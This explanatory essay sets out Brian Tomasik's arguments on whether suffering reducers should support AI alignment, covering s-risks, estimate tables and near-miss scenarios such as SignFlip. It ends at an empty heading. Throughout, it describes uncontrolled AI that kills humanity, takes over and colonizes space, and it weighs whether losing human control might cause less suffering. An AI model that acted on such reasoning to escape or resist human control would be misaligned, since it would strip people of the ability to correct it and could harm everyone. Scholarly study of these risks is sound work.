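# Brian Tomasik on whether people who want to reduce suffering should support AI alignment

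## The question, and why Tomasik expects space colonization to add suffering

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. People often support it because an advanced AI with the wrong goals might kill everyone and prevent the long future that humans and their descendants could have had. Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose main moral aim is to reduce suffering, asks whether keeping advanced AI under human control would lower or raise the total amount of suffering in the far future.

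A suffering reducer is someone whose main moral priority is to prevent suffering, above creating happiness or securing humanity's survival. Such a person might question whether to support AI alignment because humans who keep control of AI may go on to settle the galaxy, and a settled galaxy might contain far more suffering than an empty one. But an AI that escapes human control might settle the galaxy too.

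Tomasik isn't sure whether people who want to reduce suffering should support AI alignment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay he wrote in May 2014 and last updated in January 2019, he calls human-controlled AI more likely good than bad at present. He also warns that it may turn out to increase expected suffering, and he wants people to study which outcome is worse before they push far in either direction. He guesses that this first stage of study would take five to ten years.

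When a friend showed Tomasik Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2005, he assumed that Kurzweil was crazy. He changed his mind while studying computer science and cognitive science, which persuaded him that brains and programs differ in degree and not in kind. The argument about space is the older part of his work. He first set it out in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) in December 2011 and revised it until July 2019. Both essays predate current AI systems. His median guess that human-level AI was about 90 years away now looks far too long, but the argument about space depends little on the date.

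Tomasik uses "human-controlled AI" to mean advanced AI that some group of humans, good or bad, succeeds in steering. Uncontrolled AI, which he also calls "rogue AI", pursues goals that no human group chose or can correct. In a footnote to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he explains that he avoids "friendly AI" because it leaves open whom the AI is friendly to, and "aligned AI" because it suggests to him that there is a morally correct target to align it with. "Controlled" doesn't imply approval, and he wants it to include AI run by cruel people, because solving the control problem makes that outcome more likely along with the better ones.

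### How spreading into space could multiply suffering

Space colonization means that life or machines originating from Earth spread to other planets and stars and use the energy and matter there. If this happens, nearly all future minds may live away from Earth, and even if only a small share of them were miserable, their suffering could far exceed all the suffering there has been on Earth. A risk of suffering on such an astronomical scale is called an s-risk.

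Human kindness might keep that share down if human values were in charge, but Tomasik doubts they will be. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he worries that competition could favour hyper-efficient agents with no interest in fun, leisure or relationships, and that only a "singleton", a single agent or governing structure able to control evolution, could prevent this. But the singleton would have to be more than a blind optimizer and keep its values intact while it rewrote itself, and its designers would have to want something better than private gain. Even then, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld has suggested, it might fear alien rivals and rush to build stronger successors whose goals it could not verify.

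Tomasik also doesn't expect intelligence to make an agent kind. He disagrees with people who believe that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and act on it. He doubts that such a truth exists, and he sees no reason why a superintelligence would care about it if it did. For example, many brilliant people know what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway.

Even if human values prevail, people might take wildlife with them, either by terraforming planets (remaking them so that Earth life can live there) or by sending capsules of simple organisms to seed distant ones. Some enthusiasts consider this a duty. Tomasik would strongly dislike it, because he thinks that nature contains vast amounts of suffering and that most wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. He doesn't put much weight on this possibility, though, because terraforming would take at least thousands of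 years, he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred, and digital minds don't need soil or air.

Simulations are a bigger worry. A civilization with the energy of whole stars might simulate evolution on huge numbers of imaginary planets to find out what aliens are like. It might simulate nature for its beauty, or explore the space of possible minds out of scientific curiosity. In a conflict, AIs might play out vast numbers of hypothetical battles before choosing a move, as game-playing programs do today. If those simulations were detailed enough, the simulated soldiers might feel what happens to them.

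Suffering could also arise in software that nobody intended to be a mind. Tomasik uses the term "suffering subroutines" for processes inside a larger computer system that may themselves suffer. Reinforcement learning programs, which learn from something like reward and punishment, might be useful enough to run at massive scale. He would count them as suffering if they resembled the pain processes in human brains closely enough, and he fears that people would put profit and power ahead of pity. He also suspects that sources of suffering nobody has thought of yet could outweigh all the others.

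Apart from the wildlife, nearly all of this depends on whether computations can suffer. Someone who thinks that only living brains feel anything can disregard the simulations and subroutines. That leaves mainly the wildlife, which Tomasik himself suspects may be moot.

### The 70% estimate

Colonization could also reduce suffering. The best-known proposal is to send probes to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets, which the philosopher David Pearce calls a "cosmic rescue mission". Tomasik likes the idea but doubts it will amount to much. Nobody has found alien life, and any that exists may be mostly bacteria or plants. Environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and other people would not want to spend the energy unless they also planned to mine the planets. Earth's animals, by contrast, can certainly suffer, and a capsule that starts life is easier to send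 than a probe that looks after it.

He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that every planet within reach is full of suffering animals and that humanity has committed itself to helping them. He still expects total suffering to rise, because life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. (The Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light.) A civilization that harvested much more of that energy could run orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does now. Unless those computations contained exceedingly little suffering for their number, the new suffering would far exceed what the rescuers had removed. This is probably the strongest step in his case. To answer it, an optimist would have to show that future minds could be almost free of suffering, not merely better off than wild animals.

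Based on these considerations, Tomasik gives a probability of about 70% that if humans or their descendants colonize space, they will cause more suffering than they reduce. This is what he would say if he had to make an estimate, and he didn't derive it from a model. The estimate covers only suffering, but he accepts that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too, and that some people think this makes up for the added suffering. A reader who counts happiness equally could therefore accept all his premises and still favor colonization.

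The 70% estimate also doesn't account for how much suffering colonization would add or prevent. Even if the estimate is right, colonization could still reduce suffering on average, because a 30% chance of preventing an enormous amount of suffering could outweigh a 70% chance of adding a smaller amount. Tomasik's argument about energy gives some reason to think that colonization would add more suffering in the bad cases than it would prevent in the good ones. His concessions about future discoveries, discussed below, suggest the opposite.

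### If aliens would come instead

The argument so far assumes that space will stay empty if humans don't colonize it. But if aliens would later take the same territory and treat minds there worse, someone who wants to reduce suffering might prefer that humans get there first. Tomasik thinks it plausible that humans are kinder than the average civilization, and he works through an example with invented numbers.

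Suppose colonization under human values is worth −0.5 units and colonization by aliens is worth −1, where negative values represent suffering. Let P be the probability that aliens come if humans stay home. Staying home then has an expected value of −P, so colonizing space is better whenever P is above 0.5.

That calculation takes for granted that human values would control the colonization. Let Q be the probability that they don't, because evolutionary pressure has distorted them or an uncontrolled AI has replaced humans, and suppose that the result is then as bad as alien colonization. Going is now worth

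(−1 × Q) + (−0.5 × (1 − Q)).

Tomasik sets Q at 0.5, which he thinks is plausibly too low. The sum comes to −0.75, so colonizing space is better only if P exceeds 0.75. He finds it hard to be that confident about aliens, given how little anyone understands about why none have turned up, though he also cites an argument that puts their probability quite high. A reader who thinks human values have a 90% chance of staying in charge would set Q at 0.1, which lowers the threshold for P to a little above one half.

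The next version drops the assumption that uncontrolled AI does exactly as much harm as aliens do. Let H be the value of colonization by uncontrolled AI, negative if it causes suffering, and let aliens lose control of their AI as often as humans do. Going is better if

H × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q) > P × (H × Q − 1 × (1 − Q)).

With Q at 0.5, doubling both sides gives H − 0.5 > P × (H − 1). Since H − 1 is negative here, dividing by it flips the inequality:

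P > (H − 0.5) / (H − 1).

| Value of colonization by uncontrolled AI (H) | Chance of later alien colonization (P) above which it is better for humans to go |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.83 |
| −10 | 0.95 |

The worse uncontrolled AI is, the closer the threshold for the chance of alien colonizers gets to 100%. Humans and aliens run the same risk of unleashing uncontrolled AI, but if humans go first, they certainly take a risk that otherwise might never have been taken. Even if uncontrolled AI caused no suffering, the chance of alien colonizers would still have to be above one half.

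Tomasik is unsure whether colonization is good or bad on balance, and he says a main reason is that human colonization comes out better with different numbers. He also questions whether humans would be the better colonizers. Humans may be kinder, but the minds they created would probably be more like human minds, and so more likely to suffer in ways that people recognize as suffering.

### Can survivors learn first and choose later?

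Extinction-risk reducers, who work to keep humanity from dying out, can answer this uncertainty with the argument from option value, which the philosopher William MacAskill and others have made. The argument is that if nobody knows whether colonization is good, humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide. They could always stay at home, whereas extinction would leave no one to choose.

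Tomasik answers that the argument for waiting and learning more assumes future humans will do the right thing. In the cases he can imagine, he expects them to often do the wrong thing. If they discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would want to use it to run many more minds, and a fraction of those minds might suffer terribly. He concedes that waiting and learning could plausibly produce enough gains for the winners to compensate the losers, which is one reason he favors compromise with supporters of colonization.

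Brauner and Grosse-Holz reject Tomasik's wider pessimism but support him on this point. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, they defend work to prevent extinction but rate its option value as small. In their illustration, which uses made-up numbers, the morality that people would accept after ideal reflection is equally likely to focus on suffering or to balance suffering against happiness, and the future is equally likely to be controlled by good agents or by indifferent ones.

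If the suffering-focused morality is right, colonization is worth −10 under good agents and −100 under indifferent ones. If the balanced morality is right, it is worth +100 under good agents and −5 under indifferent ones. Good agents who learned that the suffering-focused morality was correct would call colonization off, changing the −10 to 0. Indifferent agents would not, so the worst case would still be −100. If all four cases are equally likely, the average improves from −3.75 to −1.25.

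*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post, argues that a civilization able to stop, reflect and shut itself down for moral reasons is unlikely to have become a dystopia in the first place. The post quotes Lukas Gloor, who makes the same criticism but thinks that option value still raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". Gloor points out that later generations will know more about the world and might find that the greatest danger lies in failing to act. One commenter worries that even careful reflection may start from the wrong values, and gives the example of a paperclip maximizer, the standard toy case of an uncontrolled AI that turns all resources into paperclips. Nobody else would be reassured if it paused for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

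The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they learned from one another. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thank Tomasik for comments on their draft, and *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, written by a philosophy student, credits its arguments to people at one organization, the EA Foundation. Still, the reasoning is easy to check independently. Option value is highest when future decision-makers are wise, but those are the futures that someone trying to reduce suffering has least reason to fear.

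### What Tomasik concedes

Learning might help reduce suffering in ways that don't depend on unusual wisdom. Tomasik notes that whoever has the power to reduce the number of suffering minds can usually increase it too, but some discoveries might only help reduce suffering. For example, people might find that certain routine physical operations amount to suffering, and that they could re-engineer them while giving up little else they value, which most people would then be glad to do.

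Tomasik guesses there is perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would broaden what he counts as suffering so much that it would include large parts of the universe. In that case, the suffering already exists, only a technologically advanced civilization could do anything about it, and the stakes could be larger than any suffering colonization would add.

His other concession is about his own values. Someone who wants to act on the morality they would hold after long reflection has a reason to want a future in which that reflection takes place. Ideally, that future would follow coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to guide AI by what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. People could then weigh every argument philosophers have made, and could even undergo extreme suffering in a controlled way to judge how bad it is. If suffering reduction were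 the most compelling view, others would come to see that. Tomasik likes this idea but doesn't expect it to happen, because those who take power have historically done so by force, and powerful agents have little to gain from caring about weak ones.

### Where Brauner and Grosse-Holz part from DiGiovanni

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are optimistic because they expect an asymmetry in what future agents will want. Those agents may come to share the values that people today would hold on reflection, or they may care about something else entirely, but they are very unlikely to want the exact opposite of those values. A paperclip maximizer, for example, has no particular dislike of flourishing lives. Most suffering would then be a side effect, while some agents would deliberately create happy minds, and deliberate effort produces much more per unit of resources than side effects do.

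This matters little to a suffering reducer, who gives the happy minds little or no weight. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that, on a strongly suffering-focused view, colonization looks negative if the universe is otherwise empty. They offer such a reader other reasons to oppose extinction. Aliens, or some later species on Earth, might colonize space with worse results. Future people might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Much of the work that prevents extinction also prevents lesser catastrophes, after which a damaged civilization might develop dangerous technology more hastily and with worse values.

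Anthony DiGiovanni has written a long critique of their article, and Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, in their own reply, recommend reading the critique alongside the article. His main moral objection is to the idea that enough happiness can make up for any suffering. This idea implies that a world of blissful people who never suffer is worse than a world with a larger number of people in unrelieved agony, as long as the second world also has enough extra lives that are barely worth living. DiGiovanni finds that unacceptable and takes it as a reason to give suffering-focused views serious weight.

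The most important disagreement for Tomasik's argument is about what well-meaning descendants would do. In estimating how much existing suffering humanity might relieve, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on goals that people today would endorse on reflection as on goals directly opposed to them. DiGiovanni would allow a ratio of at most 10 to 1. He argues that the beings who spread through space will probably be those who favour existence, and that they may try to help by creating more life, with more extreme suffering as a by-product. Using his ratio with their other figures reverses the result, so that humanity's survival causes more suffering than it relieves.

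Neither ratio is based on data, and the estimate is weak evidence because it changes sign when one guess is divided by four. But DiGiovanni is right that altruistic effort differs from effort that reduces suffering, and someone who wants to reduce suffering needs an estimate of the latter. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that their argument is weaker for anyone whose considered values differ sharply from most people's.

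Tomasik and DiGiovanni are closer on rival colonizers, because both admit to guessing. DiGiovanni generalizes the condition from Tomasik's example. If others would colonize with probability p, humanity's survival reduces suffering only if they would be more than 1/p times as bad as humans. He adds that rivals might need millions or billions of years to get started, and by then they could reach less of the universe and so do less harm. Tomasik's numbers leave out this delay.

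Doubt about the value of the future also matters to people who don't focus on reducing suffering. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may know little or nothing about whether the long-term future is good on balance, and that under a strong form of this ignorance, work on existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat extinction by AI as a special case. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave this part of the galaxy uncolonized, at least for a long time, but an uncontrolled AI that killed everyone would probably go on to colonize space itself. They conclude that preventing this kind of extinction is probably good even on the view least favorable to their general thesis. DiGiovanni very tentatively leans the other way, and thinks that uncontrolled AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Tomasik's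 70% estimate doesn't settle this disagreement, because it compares human colonization with no colonization, while the question for AI alignment is how human colonization compares with colonization by an uncontrolled AI.

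## Would human-controlled or uncontrolled AI cause more suffering?

Like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Tomasik expects that an uncontrolled AI able to kill everyone would usually go on to colonize space, so alignment would mostly change who colonizes it.

### Which AIs would stay at home?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik argues that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to learn more, which it could do by building supercomputers in space. He finds it implausible that a sufficiently advanced AI would stay on Earth, unless colonizing space proved impossible or its builders had ruled it out in a way that still held after the AI rewrote itself.

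Bostrom suggested that a "wirehead", an AI that has seized its own reward signal and aims only to keep triggering it, might have no reason to expand into space. Tomasik accepts this for simple wireheads but says a more sophisticated one might expand anyway, to defend itself against aliens or to find out whether physics allows it to get more reward before the stars die.

A satisficing AI, which stops looking once it has a good enough plan, is a more serious exception. Bostrom doubts that satisficing would help much, because an AI that accepts the first plan it finds with a 95% chance of success might pick one that uses cosmic resources and have no reason to look for a smaller one. Tomasik replies that the search might start with simple plans, or that the AI's designers might make it penalize plans that use cosmic resources. He therefore thinks a satisficing AI might kill all humans without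 spreading through space.

Weak systems, such as armed drones, might also kill people without trying to colonize space, but Tomasik doubts that they could kill everyone, because people in submarines and bunkers could wait until the machines ran out of power or ammunition. He thinks the most plausible technologies for causing extinction without colonization are borderline cases of AI, such as destructive nanotechnology or intelligent pathogens. Because he expects colonization to increase suffering, he worries more about an AI that kills everyone and then colonizes space than about a pathogen that only kills everyone. He therefore prefers research on the safety of advanced AI to research on the safety of nanotechnology or biotechnology.

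On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik estimates a 50% probability that intelligence from Earth will colonize the entire galaxy. He puts the probability that humans will die out within millions of years from something other than advanced AI at only 5%. If that is right, most of the uncertainty about who will control the future comes from AI.

### Tomasik's two lists of estimates

Tomasik argues that an uncontrolled AI might still cause suffering, contrary to the popular view that it would end suffering by killing every animal on Earth and mining every other planet. He says a paperclip maximizer clever enough to do this would also aim to do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures. It would need robots to run its mines and factories, and engineers to design them. It would replace biological minds with digital ones, some of which might suffer.

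Tomasik compared the two kinds of future using estimates he calls "made-up", in arbitrary units, with suffering again negative and prevented suffering positive. He didn't add them up, so the totals in the last row are not his.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-controlled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and the exploration of possible minds | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behavior | −10 | none given |
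| Wildlife that environmentalists preserve | none given | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | none given | −3 |
| Simulations valued for their own sake | none given | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | none given | −15 |
| Expanding the amount of physics that exists | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none given | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

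Human empathy accounts for most of the entries that favor human control. Tomasik expects most AIs to have less of it, because they would not share the conditions that produced it in humans, such as parenting. He therefore gives experiments −60 under human-controlled AI and −80 under uncontrolled AI, since humans would try to reduce the suffering involved, as they do today with laboratory animals. Both figures are large because he thinks some systems, such as brains and ecosystems, may be too complex to understand without simulating them many times in fine detail.

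Empathy might also lead people to design more humane subroutines, but Tomasik still gives human-controlled AI the worse figure for subroutines. Human values are more varied than paperclip production and might need more intelligent processes to satisfy them. They also need continual computation, because a simulated happy life has to keep running, whereas a paperclip can last a long time once it is made. He adds that most uncontrolled AIs would not make literal paperclips, and that some would have goals that also need constant computation.

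The biggest gap comes from simulations that people would value for their own sake. Tomasik doesn't expect most of these to contain intense suffering. He still gives them −100 because there might be so many and some could be horrific, such as violent video games with conscious monsters. Others might include suffering that nobody cares about, like that of insects being eaten by spiders on the ceiling at a simulated party. Humans are more likely than an AI with random goals to want large numbers of conscious simulations, because they are interested in minds like their own. They are also more sadistic than most AIs would be, which accounts for the −15.

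"Expanding physics" means making the universe larger or longer-lasting, or creating new universes, along with all the suffering these might contain. Nobody knows whether an advanced civilization could do this. Tomasik gives humans the smaller figure because some of them might object, for instance, to re-creating the Holocaust in new parts of the cosmos.

Tomasik's −10 for extreme behavior, which he marks with a question mark, covers actions such as using every available resource to search for a physical trick that would yield astronomically more of what the AI optimizes for. He thinks humans are less likely to do this, although their own extreme computations might contain more suffering.

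Only human-controlled AI gets credit for discovering ways to reduce suffering that nobody can imagine now. Without this +50, its total would be −278.2.

### How easily the ranking changes

On these figures, uncontrolled AI causes slightly less suffering, by 18.2 units, or about 8% of the larger total. Later in the same essay, though, Tomasik writes that a first-guess calculation "may tip in favor of a human-inspired AI", which doesn't match his listed numbers. He may have had other considerations in mind, and he warns that the analysis has "huge error bars".

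Changing a single entry is enough to reverse the ranking, and some changes widen the gap instead.

| Assumption | Uncontrolled AI | Human-controlled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik's figures | −210 | −228.2 |
| Valued simulations are half as bad | −210 | −178.2 |
| The uncontrolled AI is a minimizer | −60 | −228.2 |
| Nobody can expand physics | −110 | −158.2 |

The estimates for the two futures would be equal if the figure for valued simulations were about −82 instead of −100. Tomasik has no evidence that could distinguish between those numbers.

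A minimizer is an AI whose goal is to have as little as possible of something, such as cancer. A smaller universe would suit that goal better, since a larger one might contain more cancer. Tomasik suggests that this would change the −100 for expanding physics to perhaps +50, assuming that expanding the universe is twice as easy as shrinking it. He guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers but doesn't know by how much, and he thinks a sophisticated AI might well have goals of both kinds.

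Let m be the chance that an uncontrolled AI is a minimizer. The expected value of uncontrolled AI is then

−210 × (1 − m) − 60 × m = −210 + 150m.

If valued simulations are half as bad as Tomasik supposes, human-controlled AI scores −178.2, and uncontrolled AI becomes better once m exceeds about 21%. AIs that never colonize space have a similar effect. If they cause almost no suffering on this scale, uncontrolled AI becomes better once they make up about 15% of uncontrolled AIs. Tomasik says minimizers and AIs that never colonize space are the two possibilities most likely to change his mind.

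On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. He describes most of the numbers on that page as quick intuitive guesses. An earlier copy of his table gave 65%, but that was his estimate of what he would believe after another ten years of thought, so the two numbers don't show a simple change of mind.

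In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding uses Tomasik's 52% estimate to argue against the common assumption that human control is good and losing control is bad. He says people have debated for some time which would lead to less suffering, without reaching a clear consensus, and he considers it about equally urgent to avoid the worst outcomes of both. Because he cites Tomasik's estimate as his example of this uncertainty, his view is not fully independent support for the estimate.

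### Would an uncontrolled AI's workers suffer?

Stafforini, a friend of Tomasik's, filled in the earlier copy of the table, in *My beliefs*, before looking at Tomasik's answers. He put the chance that human control would mean less suffering at 5%. He expects uncontrolled AI to involve no suffering, and human-controlled AI to involve some suffering and much more happiness. He gives 5% again in *My beliefs, updated*.

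Stafforini traces the disagreement to what counts as suffering. He describes Tomasik as holding that something suffers roughly to the degree that we decide to care about it, and he rejects that view. If Stafforini is right, the uncontrolled column in Tomasik's table should be close to zero, and people who want to reduce suffering would have a strong reason to be wary of alignment. Stafforini gives happiness as much weight as suffering, so for him the extra happiness under human-controlled AI would outweigh the extra suffering.

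To argue that machines might suffer, Tomasik first considers robots that do physical work too unpredictable to program in advance. He finds it plausible that these robots would feel something like stress or fear when things went wrong, if they used algorithms like those animals use to navigate and avoid danger. He cites researchers who argue that emotion may play a central role in intelligence.

Unlike most animals, a helper robot would be willing to sacrifice itself for the AI it served, as a worker insect does for its colony. Its creator might switch off its pain in battle to make it more effective. Even then, Tomasik suggests, a decapitated robot might be distressed that it could no longer serve its creator's goals.

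Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, make a related argument from evolution. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behavior, and it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI might therefore build workers that feel pain if they were the most efficient ones, and it would have no reason to care about their suffering. Sotala and Gloor also consider a psychological theory on which negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and resources. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have use for negative emotions but little use for positive ones. The result could be a huge population that suffers and is rarely happy.

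Sotala and Gloor conclude that an indifferent AI's workers might suffer vastly more than the members of an advanced human civilization would. Tomasik instead estimates that subroutines would suffer more under human control (−30) than under uncontrolled AI (−20). Both sides accept that people would treat each process more kindly, but Tomasik thinks human goals might require many more processes that can suffer. Sotala and Gloor add that much depends on how simple a suffering process can be. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, an indifferent AI is less likely to create it by accident.

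### Dull factories and interesting futures

The amount of suffering also depends on how much of an uncontrolled AI's work needs a mind. Setting up a paperclip factory on an unfamiliar planet would take flexible intelligence, but running it might not. Tomasik imagines simple machines following a fixed process, with few accidents and no hunger, predators or conflict. If nanotechnology could make the paperclips in a few simple steps, the AI might not need conventional factories.

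Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argued in 2016 that a superintelligence might find it efficient to eliminate consciousness. In humans, consciousness is associated with new tasks that need attention, while an experienced driver on a familiar road can rely on unconscious processing. A superintelligence that had already mastered everything might have little use for slow, deliberate focus. Tomasik objects that searching a vast database could resemble the way a conscious brain recruits many of its regions to answer a question. But he is sympathetic to the general idea, and he concludes that most of a paperclip maximizer's physical activity might be fairly mechanical.

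The AI would still need a few intelligent supervisors, and it would presumably devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science, strategy and defense against aliens. But if most of the galaxy is full of dull machinery, the −80 for experiments starts to look too large. Halving it would bring uncontrolled AI to −170 and make it look even better.

The experiments might also be less detailed than the estimate suggests. Tomasik doubts that any computer smaller than a planet could simulate that planet's physics exactly, so an AI studying alien evolution would have to simplify. This might not reduce suffering much, because he expects the AI to simplify the rocks and weather but simulate the organisms, which might suffer, in more detail.

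A human-controlled future is unlikely to be dull, because people don't want it to be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed Fun Theory partly to work out how the future could avoid becoming repetitive. If novelty requires consciousness, a future that achieves this might contain vastly more sentience than one full of paperclip factories. Tomasik hopes that most of those minds would not suffer intensely, but he doesn't think this is obvious. For people who want to reduce suffering, the possible increase in sentience is a stronger reason to worry about human control than human cruelty is, because it applies even if the people in charge mean well.

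### Why brain emulations are an easier case

A brain emulation is a detailed software copy of a human brain. Tomasik thinks suffering reducers have a clearer reason to support safety work on emulations than on AI built from scratch, because people already know a good deal about what emulations would want. Like humans, they would try to increase some things and reduce others, and would usually want to colonize space. This mostly rules out pure minimizers and minds that don't colonize space, the possibilities that could make uncontrolled AI cause less suffering than human-controlled AI.

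He therefore expects an arms race between carelessly developed emulations to cause more suffering than a slower, more deliberate transition in which altruists have more influence, even if they don't give suffering special priority. Digital minds might also be less vulnerable to nuclear war and engineered diseases. If so, the emulations would probably survive to colonize space either way, and safety work would mainly affect how well they behaved.

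Tomasik mostly disagrees that unsafe emulations would be more likely to build uncontrolled AIs. Even unfriendly emulations would be extremely capable and would want to protect their own goals, so they would have as much reason as anyone to control the AIs they built. He makes an exception for rivalry, since a more unified society of emulations would feel less pressure to rush.

This argument covers only one route to advanced AI, and he doesn't consider it the most likely. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he estimates a 30% chance that emulation will arrive before AI built from scratch, assuming both are possible. He lowered this estimate after learning more about neuroscience, including how much happens inside individual neurons.

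### Whose values would humans give an AI?

Sotala and Gloor are more confident than Tomasik that alignment would help. They argue that superintelligent AI could either cause s-risks or prevent them. If nobody is in charge, competition might favor the most productive minds, even if they are anxious or miserable. Better technology would also give cruel people more power over their victims. A superintelligence with humane values could stop both. Most people don't want astronomical suffering, so Sotala and Gloor expect research on aligning AI with human values will probably make it less likely.

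Their own examples make this less reassuring, because the AIs they describe could cause suffering while doing what their designers intended. One cares only about humans and ignores the suffering of every other mind. Another gives each living person a planet or a galaxy to rule without restrictions, which they say would practically guarantee widespread cruelty. A third tries to maximize happiness and sends out colonizing robots that suffer, because designing better ones would delay the creation of enormous numbers of happy lives. Sotala and Gloor's case for alignment is strongest if "aligned" means aligned with the considered values of most people, whereas Tomasik's "human-controlled" includes control by any group that takes charge.

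Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, are more worried about ordinary human values. Alongside human misuse of AI and uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, they describe a third category that they think most discussions overlook. In this category, an uncontrolled AI faithfully pursues the flawed values people hold today. Such an AI might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to new places or create digital minds that suffer as a by-product of other work. It could also lock in present attitudes so that later generations could not correct them.

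This possibility doesn't fit neatly into either of Tomasik's columns, because the AI's goals come from humans but humans can no longer change them. Leighton and Veldran still call for responsible human control, together with a much higher priority on preventing suffering.

Their worry about lock-in matters most if human attitudes would otherwise improve. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a 60% chance that by 2100 most people, if biological humans still exist, will regard factory farming as a great evil of the past. He gives only a 15% chance that wild-animal suffering will become a mainstream moral issue by then. If he is right, locking in today's values would probably remove a substantial chance of improvement for farm animals, but a much smaller one for wild animals.

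## Partly successful alignment and designs that fail less badly

Tomasik's two lists of estimates compare an AI that people steer with one whose goals have little to do with human goals. They leave out an AI whose designers almost succeeded in giving it human values. Tomasik calls this outcome a "near miss" when the error causes great suffering.

Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that a near miss in alignment could be worse than complete failure. A paperclip maximizer would create minds only when they helped it produce paperclips. An AI with goals close to human ones might fill galaxies with creatures much like people and animals, because humans care about such creatures. A small mistake about what is good for them could then make all their lives miserable.

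He finds the same pattern in a security breach from 2016. John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake security warning by email, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. Charles Delavan replied that it was "legitimate" and that Podesta should change his password. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik points out that a correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm, but the almost correct reply helped the attackers get in.

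### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

In the case Tomasik calls SignFlip, designers tell an AI to maximize a function V, which perfectly describes human values by giving every possible future a score. Then a cosmic ray hits the computer's memory, or a programmer misplaces a minus sign, and the AI minimizes V instead. It fills every galaxy it can reach with torment and death, and the result is worse the more accurately V describes human values.

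Tomasik hopes this toy example is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays, and independent teams could each specify the goal, so that a stray minus sign would show up as a disagreement between their versions.

In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. One possible cause, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, is that the AI might leave out detail to save computing power, so its simulated people would not be faithful copies of biological ones. Tomasik finds this case perhaps slightly more realistic than SignFlip, though still too simple. It would also contain much less suffering for its size than SignFlip, because the suffering would be a side effect rather than the goal.

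In both cases, people who promote their values can make the future worse by those values. If more people came to care about insects, a SignFlip AI would be more likely to torment insects too. In MisconfiguredMinds, concern for animals could increase the number of suffering minds. Tomasik offers what he calls a crude calculation: a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer that could simulate one human might simulate about 28 cows. To someone who counts a cow as more than 1/28 of a human, a universe of disturbed cows would contain more suffering than one of disturbed humans.

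No single moral theory is the safest to give an AI in both MisconfiguredMinds and SignFlip. Negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering, wouldn't ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, so their goal avoids MisconfiguredMinds. In SignFlip, it would be as dangerous as the goal of classical utilitarians, who also count happiness, because both goals have the same worst outcome. An AI that cared only about happiness would be safer in SignFlip, since a flipped sign would only make it prevent happiness, and Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for valuing happiness alone.

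### The one-in-a-million threshold

How much a sign error matters depends on how common the thing being maximized or minimized already is. Most futures contain very few paperclips compared with the number that could exist, so someone who loves paperclips loses little if a paperclip maximizer turns into a minimizer. But if suffering is also rare compared with what is possible, an AI that minimizes it can remove only a little, while one with the flipped goal can add an enormous amount.

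Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering that it could. Let the maximum be 1, and let p be the probability that an AI taught to oppose suffering ends up maximizing it. If the teaching works, suffering falls at best to 0, so the expected amount is

(p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p.

Without the teaching, the expected amount is 0.000001. Teaching the AI to oppose suffering therefore does more harm than good if p is above one in a million.

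The one-millionth figure is a guess, and the threshold changes a great deal with the numbers used. The calculation also assumes that a flipped AI would create as much suffering as physics allows, that a working AI would remove all of it, and that an AI without this teaching could not make the same error.

| Change to Tomasik's assumptions | Chance of a sign error above which the teaching does more harm than good |
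|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A working AI removes only half of the suffering | About 1 in 2,000,000 |
| The default future contains a thousandth of the possible suffering | 1 in 1,000 |
| A flipped AI reaches only 1% of the maximum | 1 in 10,000 |

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and is undecided about whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects that it does a lot of good among people who can research problems like this one, and that wider public concern produces more such researchers. He is less sure that anyone should try to build concern for suffering into an AI's goals.

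### The sign error at OpenAI

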